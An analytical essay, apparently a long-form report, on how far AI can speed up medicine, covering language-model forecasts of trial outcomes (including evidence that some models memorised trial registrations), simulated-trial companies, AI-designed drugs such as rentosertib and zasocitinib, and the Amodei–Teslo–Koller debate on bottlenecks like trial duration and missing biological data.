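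Removing enrolment lowered Claude's AUC only to 0.90, but the models also recognised the trials. Fezzi gave them each trial's design without its name or number and asked which trial it was. Claude returned the exact eight-digit registration number, which nobody could guess from a design, for 69% of the trials, and the weakest of the four models did so for 43%. When Fezzi gave Claude only the title and number, its AUC was 0.89, nearly as high as with the full description.

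Fezzi then collected 136 trials whose status became final on or after December 1, 2025, when GPT-5.5's training data end. AUCs on these trials ranged from 0.57 to 0.72, with Claude highest. Claude's training data end later, in June 2026, so they could include many of these outcomes. But Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 was only 0.01 on the trials whose outcomes could be in Claude's training data, and 0.24 on the 43 later trials, whose outcomes could be in neither model's. If memory explained Claude's lead, the lead should have been larger on the earlier trials. Only 9 of the 43 later trials had stopped, so the 0.24 estimate is very uncertain.

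Claude probably has some real skill at this task, though much less than its first score suggested. Part of the drop may be because the later trials were harder, since they differed from the main set in several ways. An AUC of 0.72 is close to what Doane got with BioBERT, although the two studies tested different predictions.

### Simulated trials

Some companies claim to do better by simulating patients. Beasley (2026), in *AI companies run virtual human drug trials, aim to improve success*, reported for Reuters on BioinvestGPT, a small firm in Copenhagen. In July 2026 the company gave Reuters its forecasts for several well-known trials that had not yet reported. By October, six had results, and BioinvestGPT had been right about five:

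- It correctly predicted failure for Novartis's del-desiran, a drug for a rare muscular dystrophy, and for the first trial of Novo Nordisk's heart drug ziltivekimab.
- It correctly predicted a weak benefit for the heart drug Wainua.
- It correctly predicted success for a melanoma vaccine from Moderna and Merck and for Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine.
- It wrongly predicted success for Novartis's pelacarsen, which lowers a cholesterol-carrying particle called lipoprotein(a) but did not prevent heart attacks and strokes.

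Because Reuters had the forecasts in advance, the company could not quietly drop its miss. But six trials are very few. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time will get at least five out of six with probability:

6 × 0.6⁵ × 0.4 + 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.23

So a barely useful forecaster would do this well almost a quarter of the time, and someone tossing a coin would do so about 11% of the time.

Another result came in December, when Biogen's litifilimab missed its main endpoint in two phase 3 trials in the most common type of lupus, which can affect many organs (Campbell, 2026, *Litifilimab Meets Primary End Point in CLE, Misses in SLE Phase 3*). BioinvestGPT had predicted that the drug would fail in both trials. The drug succeeded in a form of lupus that affects the skin (Bell, 2026, *Biogen's closely watched lupus drug delivers mixed results in late-stage trials*), but the forecast did not cover that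 form.

The two lupus trials tested the same drug in the same disease, so it seems fair to count them as one forecast. That makes six right out of seven, which a forecaster with 60% accuracy would match or beat about 16% of the time. This record is about three times as probable if BioinvestGPT is right 85% of the time as if it is right 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, someone who began with odds of 10 to 1 against the 85% figure should still think it unlikely.

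The forecasts also varied in difficulty. Vaxcyte's vaccine resembles others already on sale, so it was reasonable to guess that it would succeed. A Biogen executive told Beasley that only two biologic drugs had ever won approval for lupus, so failure was the safer guess for litifilimab. The del-desiran forecast deserves more credit because investors had expected that drug to succeed. Novartis's shares fell 11% when it failed.

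The pelacarsen error resembles many failures of human reasoning about drugs. Bragi Lovetrue, a co-founder of BioinvestGPT, told Beasley that "we got the mechanism wrong", because the simulation had left out inherited differences in the size of the lipoprotein. He may be right, but the company found this explanation only after the trial had failed. BioinvestGPT also predicts that Takeda's zasocitinib will fail in two bowel diseases, with results due by the end of 2026. Takeda's research chief, Andy Plump, is very confident in the drug and does not think AI is close to making definitive predictions.

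QuantHealth, a company in Tel Aviv, simulates individual patients using real medical records and has published simulations of trials in ulcerative colitis and high cholesterol. Its chief medical officer, Francisco Beca, accepts that human trials will always be necessary. But he expects that within a few years people will consider it unethical to enrol patients in a trial that an AI predicts will probably fail.

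The most precise forecast of this kind was for VESALIUS-CV, a large trial of the cholesterol drug evolocumab. Yesil Science's *AI accurately predicted a major heart drug trial* (2026) describes a simulation that predicted a hazard ratio of 0.78 for major cardiovascular events. The trial found 0.75, with a margin of error from 0.65 to 0.86. The researchers say they finalized their model before the trial's results came out, but they didn't publish the forecast until months afterward, in August 2026.

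Evolocumab's effect was also unusually easy to predict, because real trials of the drug had already supplied much of the knowledge needed for a good forecast. A forecast that simply repeated the 15% cut in cardiovascular events from its 2017 trial would also have been within VESALIUS-CV's margin of error. When the same team simulated 22 older heart trials, its predictions of success were right 79% of the time.

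The same is true of *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026), which tested a model on 41 published results for treatments such as statins and blood-pressure drugs. The model predicted the direction of the effect correctly every time, and 30 of its 41 predictions fell within the published margin of error. Some of its errors involved effects outside a drug's main purpose. For example, it overestimated a diabetes drug's effect on blood pressure. The rise in blood pressure caused by torcetrapib was also outside that drug's main purpose.

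### How accurate a forecast has to be

A phase 3 trial can also be wrong. Suppose that 60 of every 100 drugs entering phase 3 work, and that each trial has 90% power and a 2.5% chance of passing a useless drug (half the usual 5% false-alarm rate, because the other half covers useless drugs that look harmful). The trials would pass 54 of the 60 drugs that work and 1 of the 40 that do not, for a total of 55%, which matches Chancellor's pass rate.

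Suppose regulators replace the trials with an AI that is right 74% of the time, as the best models are on CT Open's comparator questions, and that it is equally accurate for drugs that work and drugs that do not. They will approve 44 drugs that work and 10 that do not, and reject 16 that work. Almost one in five approved drugs will not work, compared with one in 55 after a trial. By Bayes' rule, a successful trial multiplies the odds that a drug works by 0.90/0.025, or 36, while a favourable forecast multiplies them by 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8.

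Regulators might accept a forecast that is less reliable than a trial, because patients also lose by waiting. On average, approving a drug without a trial does more good than harm if:

odds that the drug works > (yearly harm from a bad drug × years it stays in use) / (yearly benefit from a good drug × years the trial takes)

Suppose a good pill for preventing heart disease would save 4 lives a year among every 1,000 patients, and a bad one would cause 4 extra deaths, as torcetrapib did. A trial would take 5 years, but without one doctors might prescribe a bad pill for 20 years, as they did with hormone therapy. Skipping the trial would therefore save lives on average only if the odds that the pill works were better than 20 to 5, or 4 to 1. A favourable forecast from the AI that is right 74% of the time would raise the odds from 1.5 to 1 to about 4.3 to 1, just above that threshold.

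I would not trust that answer. It is too pessimistic about harm, because most failed drugs do little. But its starting odds may be too high, because they come from drugs that companies chose knowing they would have to pay for a phase 3 trial. If a forecast were enough for approval, companies would have less reason to drop weak candidates. If only one drug in four worked, a favourable forecast from the same AI would mean about even odds that the drug worked. The AI would have to be right 92% of the time to raise those odds to 4 to 1, and 98% of the time if companies also skipped the earlier phases and only 7 drugs in 100 worked.

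The AI would need this accuracy for new kinds of drug as well as familiar ones. None of these tests measured how well it predicts rare harms. For patients with only months to live, the required odds can be much lower, because a bad drug has less time to hurt them. The argument for accelerated approval is similar.

A much less accurate forecast can help a company choose which trials to run. Suppose the company has the original 100 drugs, 60 of which work, and can afford 50 phase 3 trials. If it picks drugs at random, about 30 of the 50 will work and 27 of those will pass. If it picks from the drugs that the 74% AI predicts will succeed, about 40 will work and 36 will pass, so each success takes about a quarter fewer trials. Doane cites an estimate of $3.88 billion for each approved drug, including the cost of failures, so needing fewer trials could save a lot of money.

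Even an AI that is right 60% of the time would raise the number of successes from 27 to 31. The company would pass over some good drugs and waste money on some bad ones, but the trials would still keep nearly all the useless drugs off the market.

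## How have drugs designed with AI fared in patients?

A company can also use AI earlier, to create better drugs to test. Several drugs "designed with AI" have now reached patients, but the phrase can mean that AI chose the target, designed the molecule or found a new disease for an old drug. In February 2020, for example, the British company BenevolentAI used its software to look for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19 and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis pill. AI can also tailor a treatment to each patient. Moderna and Merck use it to pick which features of a patient's tumour their melanoma vaccine should train the immune system to attack. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, say this may be the most notable late-stage use of AI, but they see it more as help with decisions about individual patients than as a new way of developing drugs.

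There is no agreed standard for how much of the work AI must do before a drug counts as an "AI drug," according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) notes that FDA approval records do not show whether a company used AI. Companies have a reason to apply the label loosely, since venture investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade. But at least one company has been more cautious. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that many people expect to become the first approved AI drug, yet the company's research president, Peter Tummino, told the trade publication PharmaVoice that he would not describe a compound from 2020 that way.

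### Rentosertib

Rentosertib fits the label much better, because Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, and the two main drugs, which the FDA approved in 2014, only slow the decline.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company found the target. Its software combined measurements from patients' lung tissue, maps of how genes interact, and the text of papers, grant applications and trial records. The researchers limited the search to enzymes in one family that were new as targets for the disease and that a small molecule could block. The software ranked an enzyme called TNIK first. Other scientists had already linked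 TNIK to several processes that drive scarring, but nobody had tried blocking it in this disease, so the software seems to have found unused evidence, much as Swanson did with fish oil.

To check the method, the researchers trained it on data from before a certain date and tested whether it could predict which targets drug companies would pursue later. This is a reasonable test of whether it picks targets that experts find promising, but drugs aimed at such targets usually fail in phase 2.

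A second program then proposed molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, whose shape was already known from X-ray studies. The first ones bound tightly, but liver extracts broke them down too quickly, they interfered with enzymes that process other drugs, and they barely dissolved. Chemists made and tested modified versions until they had one without these problems.

Insilico Medicine's *From Start to Phase 1 in 30 Months* (2022) says the company chose its drug candidate in December 2020, less than 18 months after the project began, at a cost of about $2.6 million. Eight healthy volunteers took a tiny dose in November 2021, and phase 1 began in February 2022.

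The phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Researchers randomly assigned 17 of them to placebo and 18 to each of three dosing schedules, for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a full breath. *AI Meets IPF*, an account by the company's own scientists, reports that patients on the highest once-daily dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres (margin of error 10.9 to 185.9), while those on placebo lost an average of 20.3 millilitres (margin of error from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6).

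The difference between those two groups is about 119 millilitres. A rough calculation from the published margins gives a range of about −10 to 250 millilitres, so the result falls just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. It also comes from the best of three schedules. Two patients' lung measurements had changed by more than 600 millilitres between screening and the start of treatment, which made their starting values doubtful. The researchers repeated the analysis without those two patients, but a small trial can easily mislead, because an error of that size in one patient would move the average of a 17-person group by 35 millilitres.

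The safety results were also less reassuring than the company's summary suggests. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports serious adverse events in 7 of the 18 patients on the highest once-daily dose, compared with 3 of the 17 on placebo. If the drug made no difference, chance would produce an excess at least this large about 16% of the time. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

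Insilico skipped the larger phase 2b trial that would often come next and went straight to phase 3 in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. The first patient took a dose in September 2026. Insilico Medicine (2026) plans to enrol 320 patients and treat each for 52 weeks. If half of them get a placebo, the trial can detect an effect size of about 0.32 by Lehr's formula. This is roughly half of what the phase 2a results suggest, which leaves a sensible allowance for the effect to shrink.

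Choosing a dose from groups of 18 patients is riskier. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports a phase 3 trial of admilparant, another company's drug for the same disease, in about 1,255 adults. The 60-milligram dose significantly improved lung capacity after 52 weeks compared with placebo, but the 120-milligram dose did not.

### Zasocitinib

Nimbus started from a target that other researchers had already found, an enzyme called TYK2. TYK2 passes on immune signals, including IL-23, which drives psoriasis. Bristol Myers Squibb's deucravacitinib, which the FDA approved in 2022, blocks the same enzyme, so doctors knew by then that blocking TYK2 helps patients. Nimbus had to find a molecule that blocked TYK2 more completely without blocking closely related enzymes, because blocking those can cause infections and other harm.

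Computers handle this kind of problem well. Calculating binding from physics is slow, so chemists usually do it for a sample of molecules and train a machine-learning model to estimate the rest. Nimbus combined simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Laboratory tests could then quickly show whether the best ones bound to TYK2 and not to related proteins.

Takeda, which bought zasocitinib, has completed phase 3. In two trials, 69% to 71% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. A third trial compared it directly with an older drug, deucravacitinib. *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026) reports completely clear skin in 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib and 13.9% on deucravacitinib. Stein Gold, who led that trial, attributes the difference to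 zasocitinib's greater selectivity and longer blocking of IL-23.

The comparison is good evidence that computation helped Nimbus make a better molecule, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can choose a target. Rare harms also remain uncertain. HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026) reports phase 3 data from nearly 3,000 people. Even if all of them had taken the drug, the trials could have missed a harm that affects fewer than 1 in 1,000.

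### Drugs that failed

DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, entered phase 1 in January 2020. Its makers, the British company Exscientia and Japan's Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma, called it the first AI-designed drug tested in humans and said they had found it in less than a year instead of the usual four and a half. Sumitomo dropped it after phase 1, saying only that the results had not met its criteria. In 2023 Exscientia also stopped an early trial of a cancer drug, EXS-21546, because it doubted that any dose would be both high enough to work and low enough to be safe.

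BenevolentAI's eczema ointment, BEN-2293, failed at the next stage. The company used its software to look for a target involved in both the itch and the inflammation of eczema, and chose the Trk family of receptors. In a phase 2a trial of about 90 patients, the ointment was safe but reduced neither itch nor inflammation more than placebo. Apparently the chemists had made an acceptable drug, but its target did not matter enough to the disease.

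Recursion, an American company, took longer to find out whether its drug worked. Its founders had switched off a gene in human cells to imitate cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of weak blood vessels form in the brain. They then used image-analysis software to look for known compounds that made the cells appear normal again, and one of these became REC-994. In a phase 2 trial of 62 patients, the clusters shrank after a year in half of those on the higher dose, compared with 28% of those on placebo. Recursion kept following the patients, but the apparent benefit did not last, and the company stopped developing the drug in May 2025. If it had judged REC-994 on the first year alone, it might have spent far more on a phase 3 trial.

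Recursion has dropped other drugs too. *When Innovation Becomes Narrative* lists REC-2282, for an inherited tumour disorder, and REC-3964, for a bowel infection. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that VRG50635, a drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified with AI, never got beyond an early trial.

### Better molecules or better biology?

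In *AI can now design drugs in seconds*, Dubach calls a 2024 study by Jayatunga and colleagues the first systematic analysis of AI-discovered drugs in trials. The study covered few drugs, so the margins of error below are wide. The last column gives Chancellor's pass rates for all drugs.

| Phase | Completed | Succeeded | Success rate | Margin of error | All drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 24 | 21 | 88% | 68% to 97% | 47% |
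| Phase 2 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 12% to 74% | 28% |

The high success rate in phase 1 may well reflect better molecules. Software can screen out compounds that the body would clear too fast or that would interfere with the liver, and companies can check those predictions in the laboratory before anyone takes the drug. But 47% is probably an unfair comparison, because it includes programmes that companies dropped for commercial reasons and recent phase 1 trials that also looked for efficacy. If the true rate for AI drugs were 75%, roughly the rate for all drugs in 2006–08, there would still be about a 12% chance of at least 21 of 24 succeeding. The count also included old drugs that AI had matched to new diseases, which doctors often already knew people could tolerate.

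AI drugs have shown no clear advantage in phase 2. Ten ordinary drugs, each with a 28% chance of success, would produce four or more successes about 30% of the time. Many of the AI drugs also had well-known targets, so even a high success rate would not have shown that AI understands disease better. Drugs with targets that AI chose test this more directly. So far they include the failed eczema ointment, the failed ALS drug and rentosertib, whose result is encouraging but uncertain.

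David Shaywitz's explanation, in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), is that AI does best when there are plenty of relevant data, a clear goal, and quick, cheap and trustworthy feedback. Finding a molecule that binds to a protein meets those conditions fairly well, but finding out whether blocking the protein helps a patient does not, because a result from one type of cell at one dose may not hold in another, let alone in a person. A 2026 review of the field that Shaywitz co-wrote with the chemist Andreas Bender and others used modelling to show that better success rates, especially in phase 2, would improve drug development more than equal gains in speed or cost. Yet most AI work is still on finding molecules that bind, because that is where the labelled data are, according to This Week in Cheminformatics' *Thirty Three*.

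### Where the time was saved

Rentosertib's dates show how little of the saving came after human testing began. The final row is an estimate from the trial registry.

| Step | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Start of project to chosen molecule | 2019 to December 2020 | Under 18 months |
| Chosen molecule to first human dose | December 2020 to November 2021 | 11 months |
| First human dose to first phase 2a patient | November 2021 to June 2023 | 19 months |
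| Phase 2a | June 2023 to August 2024 | 14 months |
| Phase 2a to first phase 3 patient | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 months |
| Phase 3 to main result | September 2026 to October 2029 | 37 months |

Insilico took a little over two years to reach the first human dose. Schuhmacher and colleagues' averages imply four to six years for an ordinary drug, so the company saved perhaps two to four years. Some of that saving could have come from running a small, focused project rather than from AI, and nobody has a matching project without AI for comparison.

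Human testing will take almost eight years if the registry's estimate is right, and a lead investigator expects approval three to four years after phase 3 began, if all goes well. The drug would then be approved eight to nine years after the first dose, within the usual range of eight to ten, even though Insilico skipped a trial. Patients' treatment in phases 2a and 3 lasts only about 15 months in total. Recruitment, planning and the gaps between trials account for most of the rest, and the 25 months between phases 2a and 3 offset much of the time the company had saved in the laboratory.

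Once trials begin, a company can still change the dose, the choice of patients and the design, but not the molecule. Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* argues from this that AI has to prove useful before the first human dose. The essay is deliberately one-sided, but trial schedules so far support it. Generate Biomedicines used AI to improve an asthma antibody that patients need only every six months. The company began phase 3 in January 2026 and expects to enroll patients until the first half of 2028.

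Zasocitinib has moved faster than rentosertib, although both companies chose their molecules in 2020. Zasocitinib's target was already well understood, and psoriasis patients can show a clear benefit in 16 weeks. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA is expected to decide on the drug in mid-March 2027.

As of late 2026, the FDA has not approved any drug whose target or molecule came from AI. But it has approved an old drug, baricitinib, for a use that AI suggested. The FDA authorised it for emergency use against COVID-19 in November 2020, nine months after BenevolentAI proposed that use, and fully approved it in May 2022. Baricitinib's trials could be quick for the same reasons as RECOVERY's trial of dexamethasone, another old drug.

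## How much could more capable AI speed up medicine?

The software that helped find rentosertib was much weaker than the AI Dario Amodei expects. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed, forming what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". They would design experiments and direct robots or people to carry them out, so he objects to treating AI as just a tool for analysing existing data.

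Amodei doubts that such an AI would transform the world within days, but he also doubts that it would add little. He borrows an idea from economics: an air force that is short of planes gains nothing from more pilots. When intelligence is plentiful, something else will run short, and he suggests five possibilities:

- The speed of the outside world: cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments cannot start until an earlier one has finished.
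- The need for data: particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity: in a chaotic system, even an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
- Constraints from humans: laws, habits and governments slow things down, including the legal requirements for clinical trials.
- Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

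Amodei thinks the main limits in biology are speed, data and complexity, with human constraints becoming important once trials begin. He expects most of these limits to soften over time, though he accepts that physical laws are absolute. For example, AI might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or help set up places where trials involve less paperwork.

### A century of progress in a decade

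Amodei predicts that this kind of AI would bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. His examples include CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and CAR-T therapy.

He thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. A small number of people make most of them, sometimes with little money, and often years later than they could have. Scientists knew about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on them at the same time.

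CRISPR is a good example of unused evidence, but it also shows how long a discovery can take to reach patients. Scientists showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place, and regulators first approved a treatment based on it in late 2023. If AI discovered ten equally important techniques next year, patients might still wait a decade for the treatments unless the steps after discovery became faster.

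Amodei is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, although he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years. Each experiment takes time, and researchers need a certain number of rounds to learn what they can't deduce. More copies of the AI could run more experiments at once, but they couldn't start the second round before the first had finished.

### Drugs that barely work

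Clinical trials could delay this schedule. Amodei accepts that bureaucracy slows them down, but he thinks a lot of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has significant side effects, so researchers need a large study to measure both. He expects trials of much better drugs to go much faster, with a total delay of about a year per drug. The COVID-19 vaccines took nine months, and he says they arguably should have taken about two.

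The formulas for trial size support part of this argument, since doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients needed to about a quarter. The two-month figure is harder to defend. Moderna's vaccine was authorised nine months after the first volunteer was injected, so two months would have meant mid-May 2020, ten weeks before phase 3 began. Regulators would have had early data on antibodies but no proof that the vaccine prevented illness. CureVac's vaccine, which turned out to be only 48% effective, could have been approved on the same kind of evidence. That risk might have been worth taking, but only because of the pandemic.

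### Speeding up one step

Suppose a drug takes 12 years from the first idea to approval, with 4 years of laboratory work followed by 8 years of human testing and review. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times faster, the total falls only to 8.4 years:

4/10 + 8 = 8.4

More generally, if AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster:

new time = old time × (1 − f + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Even if the laboratory work took no time at all, 8 of the 12 years would remain.

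A higher success rate would produce more drugs, but it wouldn't make each one arrive sooner. At current rates, about 67 of every 1,000 programmes that enter phase 1 win approval. If AI tripled that rate, about 200 would. Patients would be far better off, but each drug would still spend 8 years in testing and review.

The success rate can improve greatly even without very capable AI. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence* accompanies an essay by Daphne Koller, a machine-learning researcher who founded the drug company insitro. It describes how AstraZeneca became stricter about which targets and patients it chose and about whether enough of the drug reached the place it was needed. The share of the company's drug candidates that completed phase 3 successfully rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

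Deep Phenotype also estimates how much time AI could remove between the choice of a molecule and its launch:

| Part of the process | Length now | What AI could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work before human testing | 12 months | 1.2 to 3 months |
| Running the trials, including site set-up and data cleaning | 26 months | 10.4 to 15.6 months |
| Treating patients and following them | 54 months | None |
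| Regulatory review | 16 months | None |
| Total | 108 months | 11.6 to 18.6 months |

On these figures, AI would shorten the nine years by 11% to 17%, to between seven and a half and eight. Companies that sell AI tools often promise to cut trial timelines by 30% to 50%, but Deep Phenotype points out that such figures mostly cover the work of running a trial and leave out the wait for patients' outcomes.

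The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Recruitment and follow-up overlap, because the first patients start taking the drug before hospitals have enrolled the last ones. The table counts all of this overlap as follow-up. If follow-up is 40% of the total instead of 50%, the saving rises to 15–23%.

Amodei would also dispute the assumption that AI cannot shorten follow-up at all. Suppose a much more effective drug cut the 54 months to 18 and regulators halved their review to 8 months. With the larger savings from the table, the total would be:

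9 + 10.4 + 18 + 8 = 45.4 months

That is less than half the time it takes now, but still almost four years. Cutting the total to one year would require nearly everything to go as well as it did for the COVID-19 vaccines.

### Teslo's reply

The arithmetic largely supports Teslo's objection that a better chance of success does not make a trial faster. She also distinguishes trials that confirm whether a drug works from smaller, earlier trials in which researchers learn how the drug and the disease behave in people. She doubts that AI can make trials a formality until researchers have run many more of these early trials, because AI needs their data to make better predictions.

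Slow trials also affect which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study that found 112% more private research investment in blood cancers than in solid tumours. The FDA had relied on quick surrogate endpoints for about 92% of blood-cancer approvals, compared with about half for solid tumours. The study estimated that bringing a new treatment to market a year sooner would increase investment by 7% to 23%. If AI improves drugs without shortening trials, much of the extra investment may go to diseases whose treatments can be tested quickly, and ageing may continue to get little.

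*Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (Teslo, 2026) extends the argument beyond trial design, with two good examples of problems that intelligence alone does not solve. For decades, companies got fewer new drugs for each dollar of research spending, even as their scientific tools became far more powerful. And the scientists who made KJ Muldoon's gene-editing treatment know how to make one for the next child, but high manufacturing costs, partly due to regulatory requirements, make that difficult. However, Teslo also notes that the fall in drugs per dollar has eased over the past decade, partly because genetics has helped companies predict which drugs will work. AI might improve those predictions further.

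Teslo's main remedy is to start early trials sooner. In Australia, most can begin once an ethics committee has approved them and the sponsor has notified the regulator. People in the industry told her informally that this is about twice as fast as the American system, where the FDA also reviews the plan.

Amodei agrees that regulation needs to change. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expects AI to produce more drugs, better drugs and entirely new kinds of treatment. He says a typical candidate spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process, partly because regulators assume that most candidates don't work or aren't safe. He warns that without reform, AI will overload the system. According to Transformer, the remaining disagreement is that Teslo wants more and faster early trials, while Amodei wants less demanding trials.

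The regulators' assumption is still correct for most drug candidates, including those designed with AI. If AI-designed drugs begin to pass trials much more often, Amodei's case for requiring less testing of them will be much stronger.

The FDA has already reduced some of its demands. Asking for one large trial instead of two reduces cost and the number of patients needed, but it may not save much time because companies often run the two trials in parallel. The agency's October 2026 draft on gene editing could save years for some rare diseases, but it does not shorten trials for common ones.

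### Which tests could simulation replace?

In his June essay, Amodei lists six areas where AI simulation or analysis might soon replace slow or expensive experiments. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting the AI method in each area, so that companies don't have to keep running unnecessary tests after a better method exists.

| What AI might do | Evidence so far | Main saving |
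|---|---|---|
| Predict how a drug moves through the body and what it does there | Models already replace some studies of drug interactions | Some small early studies |
| Predict toxicity, to avoid tests on several animal species | Simulated heart cells predicted dangerous rhythms better than rabbit hearts did | Months before human testing |
| Choose doses more accurately | Models predict blood levels well, but benefits and harms less well | Patients in dose-finding trials |
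| Validate biomarkers with large datasets | This works only if somebody has recorded the later outcomes | Some new studies of biomarkers |
| Provide "synthetic" control groups | Outside controls help in some rare diseases, but hidden differences can mislead | Patients and recruitment time |
| Develop surrogate endpoints | Viral load worked for HIV, but no ageing clock has passed the same test | Possibly years of follow-up |

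Better surrogate endpoints would save the most time, because they could shorten the long wait for outcomes. They may also be the hardest for AI to provide by itself, because researchers have to check each one against finished trials.

If those trials already exist, AI could help a lot. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as an endpoint for osteoporosis drugs. Different companies held the data, few people wanted to pay for work that would benefit everyone, and the regulatory process was long and opaque. These problems were bigger obstacles than the science. A capable AI could have analysed the combined data quickly, but somebody would first have had to persuade the companies to share it.

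### Could enough computing or experiments remove the limits?

Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. In an online discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter objected that he imagines AI only slightly smarter than the best humans, when it could become much smarter than that. The commenter doubted that anyone could be sure a bottleneck was unavoidable if AI gave the problem many times more thought than humanity has given any subject. An Anthropic employee estimated a 30% to 40% chance of far more radical change, such as molecular machines and giant structures that collect the Sun's energy, within five to ten years of powerful AI.

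In a footnote to his essay, Amodei replies that AI will probably help build better AI, but that each further gain in intelligence will matter less once other things hold up progress. The commenter is right that nobody can list every possible shortcut, but the same argument applies to any limit, so we can't use it to estimate when AI will overcome a particular one.

Another commenter suggested that human-like robots could make experiments at least ten times faster. Robots would help most with work that takes people a long time. If a technician spends two hours preparing cells that then grow for 30 days, a robot that prepared them instantly would save only two hours. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the ageing research company NewLimit, told Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with laboratory biology, which requires many small decisions based on faint signals.

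*Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*, a forum post, argues that AI learned language from billions of examples and quick human feedback, and that medicine has nothing similar. A commenter replied that a superintelligent AI could create the missing data by running trillions of "lab-on-a-chip" experiments at once, testing human cells or tissue in tiny devices. The commenter added that it could also experiment on worms and on fish that develop cancer within weeks, or simulate biology from first principles to get the results of decades-long trials.

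The value of those chips depends on how well they predict what happens in people. Suppose one drug candidate in 1,000 would help patients, and a chip test passes 90% of the good candidates and 1% of the bad ones. About 11 of the 1,000 will pass, and only about 8% of those will help patients. Testing a trillion candidates would produce about 11 billion passes, but still only about 8% of them would help patients. Repeating the test wouldn't improve this if the chip made the same mistakes each time.

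Researchers could improve the chips by using them to test thousands of old drugs whose trial results they already know. This seems a good use of existing data, and AI could do it at a scale nobody has attempted. But the chips would be most reliable for drugs that resemble the old ones. For a new kind of drug, researchers would have less evidence that a good result on a chip meant a good result in a patient.

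Fully simulating one patient for a year, atom by atom, would take about 10²⁷ times as much arithmetic as today's largest AI training runs. One commenter on Amodei's essay imagines energy production growing by a factor of 10¹⁵ and computers becoming at least a million times more efficient. If the computing available for one simulation grew by both factors, to 10²¹ times that of today's largest runs, it would still be too small by a factor of about a million. Devoting a much larger share of the world's energy to the simulation could close part of the gap.

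The simulation's steps have to run in order, so more energy would not solve the problem of speed. Each step covers 2 femtoseconds of the patient's life. To run faster than real time, the computer would have to complete each step in less than 2 femtoseconds. Light travels only 0.6 thousandths of a millimetre in that time. No known kind of computer could work that fast, so the simulation would take longer than observing the real patient.

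The commenter who proposed simulation expects AI to use simpler models at larger scales, as weather forecasters do, instead of following every atom. That is much more plausible, but someone still has to measure the numbers that go into those models.

### Koller's missing data

Koller thinks researchers have measured far too little. *Introducing Deep Phenotype*, from her company insitro, summarises her complaint about drug design as "better keys" for the "wrong locks", meaning well-made molecules for badly chosen targets.

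In DeepTech's *机器学习先驱Daphne Koller警告：AI制药不是魔法棒* (2026), Daphne Koller argues against expecting an AI to find new disease mechanisms by reading every paper. Papers record only experiments already done, and nobody has systematically measured many of the processes behind disease. She particularly wants data on what happens when researchers change something in a cell, for example by switching off a gene. She estimates that a fairly complete map of causes would take about 1,000 times as much data as exists now.

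Deep Phenotype estimates that switching off each gene in each type of cell would take around 10 million experiments, since humans have about 19,400 protein-coding genes and at least several hundred types of cell. Researchers have so far tested about 10,000 different changes, mostly in a few cell lines.

This may exaggerate the gap, because researchers have tested many of the same changes in more than one kind of cell. A 2026 dataset called X-Atlas/Pisces covers the whole genome in 16 cell types or conditions. If it includes nearly every gene in each, it contains about 300,000 of the 10 million combinations, and the gap is closer to 30-fold. But changing two genes at a time would raise the total to at least 10 billion experiments, even without varying the dose, the timing or the stage of disease.

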